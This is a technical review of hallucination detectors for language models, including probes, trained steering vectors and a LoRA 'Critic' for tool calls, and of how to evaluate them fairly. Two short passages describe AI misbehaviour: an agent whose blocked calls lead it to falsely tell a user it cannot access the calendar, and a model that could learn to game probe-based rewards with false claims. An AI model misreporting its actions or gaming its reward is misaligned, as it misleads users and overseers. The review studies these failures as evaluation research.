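Hu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the large gains from LoRA probes or the Critic come only from updating the weights. Training towards the detection labels seems to matter. The results don't show whether the labels strengthen a distinction already present in the model's states or create a new one. Adapters can make sound and hallucinated states harder to separate, so linear separability isn't a fixed property of the base model.

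### Control tasks and the missing experiments

Ordinary probes raise a simpler version of this problem. A probe might predict a property accurately because the hidden states encode it, or because the probe has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on labels that the network would not be expected to encode.

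Their main task was to label each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe could memorise the control labels almost as well as it learned the real task, its accuracy was weaker evidence of what ELMo's hidden states encode. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy only to 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

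Another baseline was an untrained network. A linear probe on its states was 96.3% accurate, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training that layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

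Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes them as a baseline for probe accuracy. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on small networks trained to track whether a count is odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

A good control has to account for the shortcut a detector might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels had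 a higher AUROC than this control, by 0.284 on average for LLaMA-3.1-8B and by 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so they had learned something beyond position.

For tool calls, the obvious shortcut is the field's name. If users in the training data often leave out dates but usually name a destination, a detector could do fairly well by flagging every date. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh could shuffle the labels among fields with the same name and retrain the Critic to measure how well it does from the names alone. They could also give every field name a fixed random label to measure how easily the adapter memorises.

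A control task with random labels would show what the adapter can learn, but not how it solved the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through its prompt. The method was 74.5% accurate on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The same doubt applies to an adapter, which uses the whole network, so a high score on random labels would need careful interpretation.

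The number of labels the Critic needs would therefore also be informative. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly it can encode the labels given the hidden states, which takes into account how hard the labels are to learn. A simple version would train the Critic on 100, 1,000 and 16,000 examples. If the adapter reaches 0.9 after 100 examples, it probably has a strong signal to build on. If it improves steadily up to 16,000, it is more likely to be learning much of the distinction from the labels.

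The most revealing control might be to train the same adapter, with the same number of labels, to report a property that the text determines but the base model has no obvious reason to track, such as whether a value first appeared in the user's second message. If this adapter did as well as the Critic and transferred as well to new tools, the Critic's high scores would be poor evidence that Qwen3-4B already represented the date as missing. If it needed many more labels or failed on new tools, the case for amplification would be much stronger.

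## How these detectors are tested

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores agree with a set of labels. Training and testing can take thousands of labels, so researchers usually have software assign them. The software makes mistakes, and a detector trained on its labels can score well partly by learning to predict those mistakes. TSV, the LoRA probe and the Latent Critic each use labels from a different source.

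### Similarity to a reference answer

Park and colleagues label an answer truthful if BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two texts are, scores it above 0.5 against a reference answer. Many other papers use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers.

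If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the score is 2/7 (about 0.29), because the shared sequence is one word, which is all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. With the usual threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "3 July 1980" and the model writes "4 July 1980", the score is 0.67, so the wrong date counts as correct.

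*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much such errors matter. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini relabel two small models' answers to three sets of questions, and three people judged 200 of the answers. The judges agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

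The new labels changed which detector looked best. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open. Effective rank measures how many dimensions the hidden states spread over, and perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
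| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper reports a 45.9% fall in the score for perplexity, but that is the drop divided by the new score. Relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Some scores rose, including the one for semantic entropy with LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, which went from 0.769 to 0.832.

BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, predicted GPT-4o-mini's labels less accurately than the simpler ROUGE. Its AUROC was 0.77 for LLaMA's answers and 0.73 for Mistral's, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE. The researchers didn't test BLEURT.

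TSV outperforms the passive probe with either set of labels, but the size of its lead varies. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of BLEURT to produce the labels, the lead on TruthfulQA shrank from 6.0 to 4.4 points with LLaMA but grew from 5.6 to 19.5 points with Qwen. On SciQ, it grew from 8.5 to 9.0 points with LLaMA and from 0.5 to 6.0 with Qwen. These changes are larger than most of the differences that papers in this field report as improvements.

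### A model that searches the web

Long answers have no reference text, so Obeso and colleagues had Claude check each name, date and citation online. A person independently checked 50 of these details and agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. With a sample this small, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

In the test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out for checking, so it missed only the ones it didn't pick out. The main tests score only the details that Claude picked out, so an error that Claude overlooks doesn't count against the probe.

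The false flags matter more for the scores. Suppose an answer set has 800 true details and 200 false ones, and Claude flags all the false ones as hallucinated but also flags 15.8% of the true ones. Of the 326 flagged details, 126 are then true. Scored against these labels, a perfect detector, which gives every false detail a 1 and every true one a 0, would have an AUROC of about 0.81, counting ties as half.

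The LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.894 on LongFact. Claude may have been more accurate on natural text than on the planted errors, or false details may have been more common than in this example. The probe may also have learned Claude's labeling habits. If Claude tends to flag obscure but true details, a probe trained on its labels will learn to flag them too, and the test will count those flags as correct.

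As a further check, the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, to relabel 224 answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.923 against the new labels and 0.910 against the old ones, so the results don't depend on one annotator's quirks. But the two annotators come from the same company and could make some of the same mistakes. A larger set of human labels would be a stronger test.

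### A simulated user's record

For tool calls, the label depends on what the user has said, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh track this with a simulated user. Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model than the ones under test, plays a user with a hidden goal, such as flying from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027. After each message, it updates a record of what it has revealed. After "I want to fly to Sydney", the record has a 1 for the destination and a 0 for the origin and the date.

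If the base model then fills in a date, the software flags it. A text search removes the flag if the value appears word for word in the user's conversation. If it doesn't, the 122-billion-parameter model checks whether the user implied the value, and removes the flag if so. These labels matched human judgement in 89% of cases. One person then reviewed all the test data and corrected the labels.

The text search probably caused errors, because about half of the invented values in the corrected test data appear somewhere in the conversation. If the search worked as described, it would have accepted many of these values, and the human checker would have had to restore the flags. Nobody corrected the 16,000 training examples, so the Critic may have learned from many calls wrongly labeled as sound.

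A second person's labels would show how much people agree on borderline cases, such as an invented subject line in an email. Ideally, that person wouldn't see the software's labels, since it is easy to accept a plausible label that is already there.

### Test sets that give the answer away

Some datasets supply the answers instead of collecting them from the model under test. HaluEval, for example, contains false answers that ChatGPT was asked to write. A detector can then succeed by recognising differences in wording between the true and false answers.

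In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a score based only on how many words two answers share. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that much of the reported progress comes from how researchers built the datasets.

This baseline uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. The paper's formula also compares the true and false answers in a pair with each other. That would give both the same score, so the code presumably does something else. A text classifier that never sees the reference would be a cleaner test.

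Other evidence does suggest that HaluEval is too easy. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) had seven small models read finished answers and trained classifiers mainly on the models' internal signals. Every reading model, even one with 0.5 billion parameters, scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that six models wrote from source texts, the best classifier for each reading model scored between 0.81 and 0.84.

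TSV's scores on TruthfulQA don't have this particular weakness, because Park and colleagues had the model under test write its own answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that 22 detectors all scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark. Singh and colleagues' results contradict that, and the amount of data may explain the difference. Singh and colleagues trained their specialised classifier on more than 10,000 RAGTruth answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 in total, including 100 for testing. With that many test answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so a weak but real detector could easily appear no better than chance.

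### What AUROC hides

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. If every alarm interrupts a user, only the thresholds with few false alarms matter. The table shows the share of invented values in Qwen3-4B's tool calls that detectors caught at four false positive rates.

| Detector | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic, in distribution | 38.7% | 75.5% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
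| Latent Critic, out of distribution | 38.9% | 68.5% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| External judge, in distribution | 28.3% | 63.2% | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Linear probe, in distribution | 3.8% | 20.8% | 41.5% | 66.0% |
| Token entropy, in distribution | 1.9% | 17.0% | 21.7% | 40.6% |

Neither AUROC nor this table shows how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how common faulty calls are. In the Critic's in-distribution test, 35% of calls contained an invented value. At that rate, 3,500 of 10,000 calls would be faulty. With a 1% false positive rate, the Critic would catch 1,355 of these and raise 65 false alarms on the other 6,500, so about 95% of its alarms would be right.

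If only 1% of 10,000 calls were faulty, the Critic would catch 39 of the 100 faulty calls and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 28% of its alarms would be right. Its AUROC would be the same. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh chose scenarios that reliably trigger hallucinations, which is a sensible way to collect examples but makes the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be where users make clearer requests or the base model is better.

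The 1% column is also very imprecise. The in-distribution test had 197 calls without an invented value, so a 1% false positive rate means one or two false alarms. A single additional difficult call could move the threshold and change the recall considerably. If the actual false positive rate at that threshold were 3% and 1% of calls were faulty, only about 12% of alarms would be correct.

The paper notes that the Critic's recall at a 1% false positive rate hardly changes on unfamiliar tools. But the threshold for each column is chosen using the test data, so the out-of-distribution row uses thresholds fitted to the new tools. A developer would have to choose a threshold in advance, and the table doesn't show how well that would work, since the false positive rate could change when the tools do.

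### Comparisons that aren't like for like

The Critic's test included wrong-tool calls, but the linear probe's didn't. This difference could account for about 2 points of the Critic's AUROC in distribution. On unfamiliar tools, only 16 of the 522 calls used the wrong tool, so the difference could account for at most about 0.3 points, which is too little to explain the Critic's lead over the probe.

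Another problem is that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did not compute F1 the same way for every detector. For the Critic and the external judge, they used the written verdicts. For the probe and the entropy scores, they tried every threshold on the test data and kept the best F1, which they acknowledge inflates the score. In distribution, the judge had a much higher AUROC than the probe (0.915 versus 0.782), but their F1 scores were nearly equal (0.695 and 0.697).

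An F1 score also needs to be compared with that of a detector that flags every call. Of the calls that were either sound or ungrounded, 46% were ungrounded, so such a detector would score 0.63. Semantic entropy scored 0.62 even with the best possible threshold.

Including simple methods in a test can reveal that a comparison is weak. On unfamiliar tools, the simple text search had an AUROC of 0.731, while the linear probe had only 0.616. The Critic's 31-point lead over the probe is therefore weaker evidence for editing hidden states than it looks. The Critic led the text search by 19 points and the external judge by only 4.

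### Length as a stand-in for error

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a detector can do fairly well by responding to length. When the prompt included example answers and GPT-4o-mini labeled the models' answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for LLaMA and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore. EigenScore was also strongly correlated with length, at 0.83 for LLaMA and 0.89 for Mistral.

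Labels based on similarity make this worse. ROUGE consistently scored answers of more than 100 tokens below 0.3, whether or not they were correct, so it labelled them all as hallucinated. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, although the answers contained nothing new.

These experiments used detectors that need no labelled training data. A trained vector or adapter could be more vulnerable, because it learns whatever predicts the labels. Park and colleagues don't compare TSV with a length baseline, so some of its success on BLEURT labels could come from length.

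Vijayvargiya and Lokesh checked how much of the Critic's performance could be explained by call length. They sorted Qwen3-4B's calls by length into four equal groups. In the shortest group, 45% of the calls were faulty, compared with 70% in the longest. Knowing only a call's group would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Within each group, where length can help much less, the Critic's AUROC was still at least 0.955, so length explains little of its performance.

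### Transfer to new data

A detector's performance can also depend on the kind of answer in its training data. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short trivia answers or long factual ones, then tested each probe on both kinds. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on trivia. On long answers, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers.

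Adding more trivia questions didn't close this gap, which is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label. One reason may be that a short answer has only one fact to judge, so a probe can do well by detecting whether the subject is generally familiar to the model. A long answer may describe a familiar subject correctly and then get one date wrong. The researchers expect LoRA probes to show the same pattern but didn't test them.

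A signal can reverse when the task changes. Singh and colleagues tested their classifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking tasks that they hadn't used in training. Depending on the reader, six to nine of the signals changed direction, so values that had indicated a hallucination now indicated a sound answer. The classifiers' AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.77.

The researchers attribute much of the drop in performance to the length of the source texts. They had cut every source to 1,200 characters in training, but the sources in the new tasks averaged about 3,000. Word overlap between answer and source was one of the signals that reversed. They expect longer training texts and more varied data to recover most of the loss, but they haven't shown this. MiniCheck-FT5, a model built to check claims against a text, did better on the same tasks. Its accuracy, averaged over the two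 classes, was 75%, compared with 67% to 70% for the researchers' approach.

A single transfer score is hard to interpret because the new data may differ in topic, answer length, source length and share of hallucinations all at once. Changing one of these at a time would show what the detector depends on. For tool calls, a developer could first rename only the tools' fields, then change only the conversations.

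### Ignorance and errors despite knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or despite having learned it. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues argued that most earlier work on correcting hallucinations did not separate these two kinds of error. Combining them can make a steering method look worse than it is, because steering cannot supply an answer the model never learned.

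An answer counted as known if at least four of five samples were right, as unknown if none was, and as undecided otherwise. Each model needed its own labels, because models differ in which questions they answer correctly. The method is rough, since an answer that a model gets right only 60% of the time would still count as known about a third of the time.

To produce errors on questions that the model could answer, one test put three wrong examples before each question, such as one that gives helium as the element with the symbol H. It also put three correct examples before the same question. A case counted as a hallucination if the model answered correctly after the correct examples but ranked the right answer lower after the wrong ones.

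Detectors need the same separation because a high overall score can hide failure on one kind of error. A probe that recognises unfamiliar subjects could catch most errors from ignorance and miss the others. Suppose 90% of the errors in a test come from ignorance, and the probe's AUROC is 0.95 on those and 0.5, no better than guessing, on the rest. Its overall AUROC is still 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

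The trivia test for LoRA probes can't reveal such a failure because it leaves out questions that the model answers inconsistently. This removes almost every question that the model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong. The remaining errors mostly come from facts the model never learned or misconceptions it always repeats.

### Controls for a fair test of an edit

A paper might report that a probe's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88 when an edit is active. To attribute the gain to the edit, the researchers would have to run the same network with and without it and train both probes on the same labels. The probe on the unedited network should also get the same choice of layers, the same amount of tuning and any extra data the other probe gets, such as pseudo-labels or validation answers. If it then reaches 0.86, the edit accounts for only 2 of the 8 points. The comparison between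 linear and LoRA probes comes close to this standard, but the one between TSV and the passive probe doesn't.

Comparing the detector with a text-only judge of equal size shows whether it needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. The fairest judge is a separate copy of the base model, trained on the same labels to read the finished output. It should give a probability instead of a verdict, so that researchers can compare the two at the same false positive rate. If the judge matches the detector's score of 0.88, the edit may still be worth using because it is faster, but it hasn't revealed anything beyond what is in the text.

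To test whether the trained vector matters, researchers can add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and train a new probe on the resulting states. They would need to try several random vectors, since one might help by luck. If random vectors produce half the trained vector's gain on average, then half of that gain comes from disturbing the network and the other half from what the vector learned. For an adapter, ordinary fine-tuning without detection labels provides a similar comparison.

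To test the whole procedure, researchers shuffle the training labels, repeat every step, including the choice of layer, and test the result on the true labels. The average AUROC over many shuffles should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information about the test answers has leaked into the training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use 30 shuffles for their permutation tests, which is enough to spot a large problem, but the smallest p-value they can give is 1/31, or about 3%. This check differs from a control task, which measures how easily a detector can memorise arbitrary labels.

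Researchers should set a maximum false positive rate before they look at the test data, choose the detector's threshold on separate outputs, and report both the measured recall and the measured false positive rate. The maximum depends on how common hallucinations are. If 1% of calls are faulty and a detector catches 40% of them, its false positive rate must be about 0.4% for half of its alarms to be right. Measuring a rate that low to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 25,000 correct calls, more than a hundred times as many as in the Critic's in-distribution test.

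## Running the detector and acting on its alarms

TSV, LoRA probes and the Latent Critic edit the hidden states at different times. The timing determines whether the edit can change the answer, how early an alarm comes and how much computation the detector needs. In experiments, alarms have helped systems withhold doubtful answers and have sometimes led an agent to ask the user for missing information. Editing the hidden states to repair answers has worked much less well.

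### After, during or alongside the answer

| | TSV | LoRA probe | Latent Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the edited network runs | After the model finishes | While the model writes | In parallel with the unedited model |
| Can the edit change the answer? | No | Yes | No |
| When the alarm comes | After the whole answer | At any token | After the tool call, before software executes it |
| Extra processing | Another pass over question and answer | Almost none | A second pass over every token |

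TSV, LoRA probes and the Critic all need access to the model's weights, so customers of a commercial model can't add any of these detectors unless the provider allows it. TSV and LoRA probes also need software that exposes hidden states. The Critic gives its verdict as ordinary text, so a provider that let customers load adapters could support it even if hidden states stayed private.

If the software displays the answer as the model writes it, the user will have read it before TSV's score arrives. The second pass is much faster than writing, because the network can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. The vector doesn't affect the layers below it, so with the vector at layer 8 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, only the 24 layers above it would have to run again if the software had saved the hidden states at layer 8.

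A LoRA probe adds only a short calculation per token and can raise an alarm mid-sentence, but not before the mistake. In "born in 2002", the probe's score may rise only at "02", so a developer who wanted to hide the error would have to delay the display by a few tokens.

Developers can also leave a LoRA probe's adapter off while the model writes and turn it on only to check the finished answer. The adapter then can't alter the answer, so training needs no KL penalty, but detection requires a second pass and gives no early warning. Obeso and colleagues already run their probes this way when they test them on other models' text.

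### A short delay but about twice the computation

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh measured how long each detector delays a tool call. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, the Critic added 58 milliseconds on average, the external judge 884 milliseconds, and semantic entropy with ten samples more than 12 seconds. In vLLM, a faster program for serving models, the Critic added less than 10 milliseconds per executed call. They give no vLLM figure for the judge, so the fair comparison is between 58 and 884 milliseconds, a 15-fold difference. The 10-millisecond figure may also understate the Critic's delay, because an executed call needs only the verdict "ok", while a list of invented fields takes longer to write.

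The delay is short because only the trigger token and the verdict remain when the base model finishes. The paper doesn't report the total computation or memory, but the design implies both are substantial.

To write a token, a model needs the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in every layer. Serving software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The Critic's adapter changes the matrices that produce keys and values, so it can't use the base model's cache. Greenewald and colleagues explain that with an ordinary LoRA adapter, the text has to pass through every layer again, because a change to one layer's attention alters the input to all the layers above.

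By this reasoning, the Critic roughly doubles the computation and needs a second cache. Each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At two bytes per number, that comes to 147,456 bytes per token, or about 0.6 gigabytes for a 4,000-token conversation. The Critic's cache adds another 0.6 gigabytes.

Doubling the computation doesn't necessarily double the time. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* that memory speed limits how fast a model generates text, while computing power limits how fast it processes a prompt. The base model and the Critic share nearly all their weights, so a graphics processor can fetch each shared weight once and use it for both. The second pass may therefore take hardly any extra time on a lightly loaded machine, but on a busy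 server it uses capacity that could serve other people.

The judge's delay of 884 milliseconds presumably includes reading everything from the beginning. A judge could also shorten its delay by reading the conversation and the call while the base model is still writing. It would still need its own weights in memory, about 8 gigabytes for a model with 4 billion parameters.

An adapter that switches on only at the trigger token would avoid most of the second pass. Greenewald and colleagues show that, with T tokens in the base model's cache and n new ones, the computation needed to start such an adapter grows with T × n. For an ordinary adapter that starts after the base model finishes, it grows with (T + n)². With 2,000 cached tokens and 5 new ones, T × n is 10,000 and (T + n)² is about 4 million.

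Li and colleagues built this into vLLM. vLLM labels each block of its cache with a code that depends on the tokens and the active adapter, so an adapter normally can't use the base model's blocks. They left the adapter out of the code for tokens before the trigger, so the adapter could reuse those blocks. In their tests, the adapter finished its output up to 58 times faster than an ordinary one. The Critic already avoids most of that wait by running in parallel, so the change would mainly save computation and memory.

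One of Greenewald and colleagues' late adapters estimates how likely the base model's answer is to be right. It writes a digit from 0 to 9, standing for a probability from 5% to 95%. Its digits differed from the target digits by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary adapter. The targets were another method's confidence estimates, so this test doesn't show how well the digits predict whether an answer is right.

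### Withholding doubtful answers

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using LoRA probes trained with the KL penalty. If any token's score exceeded 0.5, the software replaced the answer with an admission such as "I don't know". Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but it attempted only 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%.

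The table converts the published percentages into answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right, no monitoring | Right, monitored | Wrong, no monitoring | Wrong, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

Monitoring removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half the right answers too high for practical use.

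Whether it is too high depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For Llama-3.3-70B, monitoring removed 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones, so monitoring helps if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The balance would be worse on easier questions. If the model got 900 of 1,000 questions right and the detector made errors at the same rates, monitoring would remove 83 wrong answers and 492 right ones. It would then help only if a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

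A higher threshold would keep more of both kinds of answer. The published results don't show whether a threshold on token entropy would do as well, although entropy was a strong detector on short trivia questions.

An alarm can also prompt a revision. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), one probe finds factual claims in a text and another classifies them as supported or hallucinated. The model then gets a flagged claim in a new context and revises it, and the probes' scores serve as a reward in training. The model could learn to write claims that score well whether or not they are true. The researchers trained the probes on a frozen copy of the model. Scoring with that copy would prevent the model from changing the hidden states the probes read, but the model could still learn wording that earns high scores for false claims.

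### Telling an agent which value it invented

Software can intervene after a model makes a tool call but before the call causes harm. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh put the Critic in a loop with the base model, blocked every call the Critic flagged, and returned either a generic or a specific error message. The generic message stated only that the call had been blocked because of a hallucination, while the specific message also named the invented field. Both versions used the Critic as the detector, so the comparison was meant to isolate the value of naming the field.

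The table shows the results for 500 in-distribution tasks.

| Measure | No detector | Generic message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed values that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required values the agent got right | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Sound calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovery after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

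Naming the field helped the agent recover more often and with fewer failed attempts (1.06 on average, compared with 1.47). In one example, a user asked for power-saving mode without choosing a level, and the model filled in "medium". After the Critic flagged that field, the agent asked the user, who picked "maximum", and the next call succeeded.

But 63% of the blocked cases never recovered. For example, after the Critic flagged the date, time and duration of the meeting with Sarah, the agent asked for the day and time but guessed the duration again. When the software blocked that call too, the agent hallucinated again, telling the user that it was having trouble accessing the calendar. A message that tells the agent to ask the user for each missing value might work better than one that only lists the errors.

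The fall in false blocks doesn't mean the detector became more accurate. In the separate detection test, the Critic flagged about 6% of sound calls, which is between the two rates in the table. False blocks may have been more common with generic messages because the agent repeated calls that the Critic had wrongly blocked, so the same mistake counted several times.

The messages may also differ less than intended. In one of the paper's examples, a message labelled "generic" names the invented fields. That could be a mistake in the example, but if the experiment used such messages, the published gain would understate the benefit of naming the fields.

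The specific message led to only 1.8 percentage points more completed tasks than the generic one, about the same as the margin of error on each figure. About three in ten executed values were still wrong, so the Critic can't be the only safeguard for an action that is hard to undo. Using the external judge as the detector might have produced similar gains, but the experiment didn't test this.

On 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools, recovery rose from 20.0% to 29.3%, but the agent completed about 2% of tasks with or without the Critic. Only 27% of the failed conversations contained an invented value or a wrong tool. Most of the others failed for reasons such as malformed calls, which a perfect detector of invented values wouldn't fix.

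### A clinical test of repairing errors

The internal signal that a detector uses to recognize a wrong answer might also help correct it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* on medical triage, which means deciding which patients need urgent help. They gave 400 patient messages to Qwen2.5-7B, 144 of which described a hazard. A physician wrote half of the messages for the study, and the other half were real. A keyword search counted a hazard as caught if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

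The model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of up to 0.982. The paper calls this mismatch a gap between knowledge and action.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The keyword search missed replies that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", and with a broader search, the model caught 105 hazards. The probe could also use a message's source to predict whether it was hazardous, because the physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real. A detector that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Even at layer 0, the probe scored 0.964, so much of its success may come from the messages' wording.

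To correct the model, Basu and colleagues used what they call a truthfulness separator vector. They computed it by subtracting the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for caught ones and scaling the result to length 1, whereas Park and colleagues trained theirs. They then added a multiple of it at layer 23 of 28 while the model wrote its reply. Unlike the original vector, this one can change the text, so the triage experiment tests steering, and its failures aren't evidence of how well the original detects hallucinations.

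At strength 1, the vector fixed 5 of the 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 5 that it had caught, while a random direction fixed 7 and broke 7. At strength 5, the vector fixed 10 more than it broke, while the random direction broke 6 more than it fixed. At strength 10, the vector fixed 19 and broke 4, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction. The vector therefore probably helps when it is strong enough, but even at strength 10 it left 60 of the 79 errors in place.

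Some of the 19 repairs may only be changes in wording, since the broader search suggests the model had already recommended action in about half of the "missed" cases. The paper also doesn't report how steering affected the 256 benign messages, which matters because a vector that made the model recommend a doctor to everyone would fix every missed hazard but be useless for triage.

The study's other methods didn't do better. One used Steerling-8B, a second model that routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. Turning down the concepts linked to hazards fixed 17 of 85 missed cases and broke 25 of 47 correct ones. Turning down random concepts fixed 26 and broke 29.

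### Why separating answers doesn't repair them

A probe may rely on a signal that has little influence on the text, even when a more influential one is available. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the averages for true and false answers differ by 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 for the first number and 0.2 for the second. The second number separates true from false answers better, because its averages differ by a full standard deviation, compared with half of one for the first.

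If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear probe weights each one by its difference divided by its variance. The weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and 0.2/0.04 = 5, so the probe relies almost entirely on the second number. If the model's answer depends on the first number, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction will barely change the answer.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the difference of the averages and a probe adjusted for variance in this way. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of the averages than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

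That result can't fully explain the triage failures, because the triage vector was already a difference of averages. Such a vector includes every difference between the two groups, whether or not it matters for the answer. Steerling-8B caught 7 of 9 paediatric emergencies but none of the 10 medication-list problems. If Qwen showed a similar pattern, its vector would partly point from medication lists towards sick children. Adding that vector to a message about medication wouldn't make the problem seem more urgent.

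Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express the effect of a small edit as the product of three factors. Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to any movement in the chosen direction. Responsiveness depends on how probable the desired words already are. Alignment depends on whether the edit favours those words over others. If any factor is close to zero, the effect is too, and an edit with negative alignment makes the desired words less likely.

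If the desired words have a total probability q, the responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.03 when q is 0.1%, so the same push has about a sixteenth of the effect. In experiments on four models, edits that kept the text fluent gave about 94.5% of the added probability to tokens already among the top 2.5%. An edit is therefore unlikely to produce a fact to which the model assigns almost no probability.

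The same paper shows that probes don't have to be poor at steering. When Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to directions that affect the output, the probes' median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and their accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3%. The concepts tested included expressions of trust and place names, so a similar gain for factual errors remains to be shown.

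When steering can't correct an error, a more realistic aim may be to make the model answer "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards that answer on 4,000 factual questions. They grouped the errors by how many of five further samples repeated the wrong answer. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on errors repeated in at most two samples, but only 2 to 5 points more often on errors repeated in at least four. It rarely produced a right answer, even when the model had answered correctly in one of the samples.

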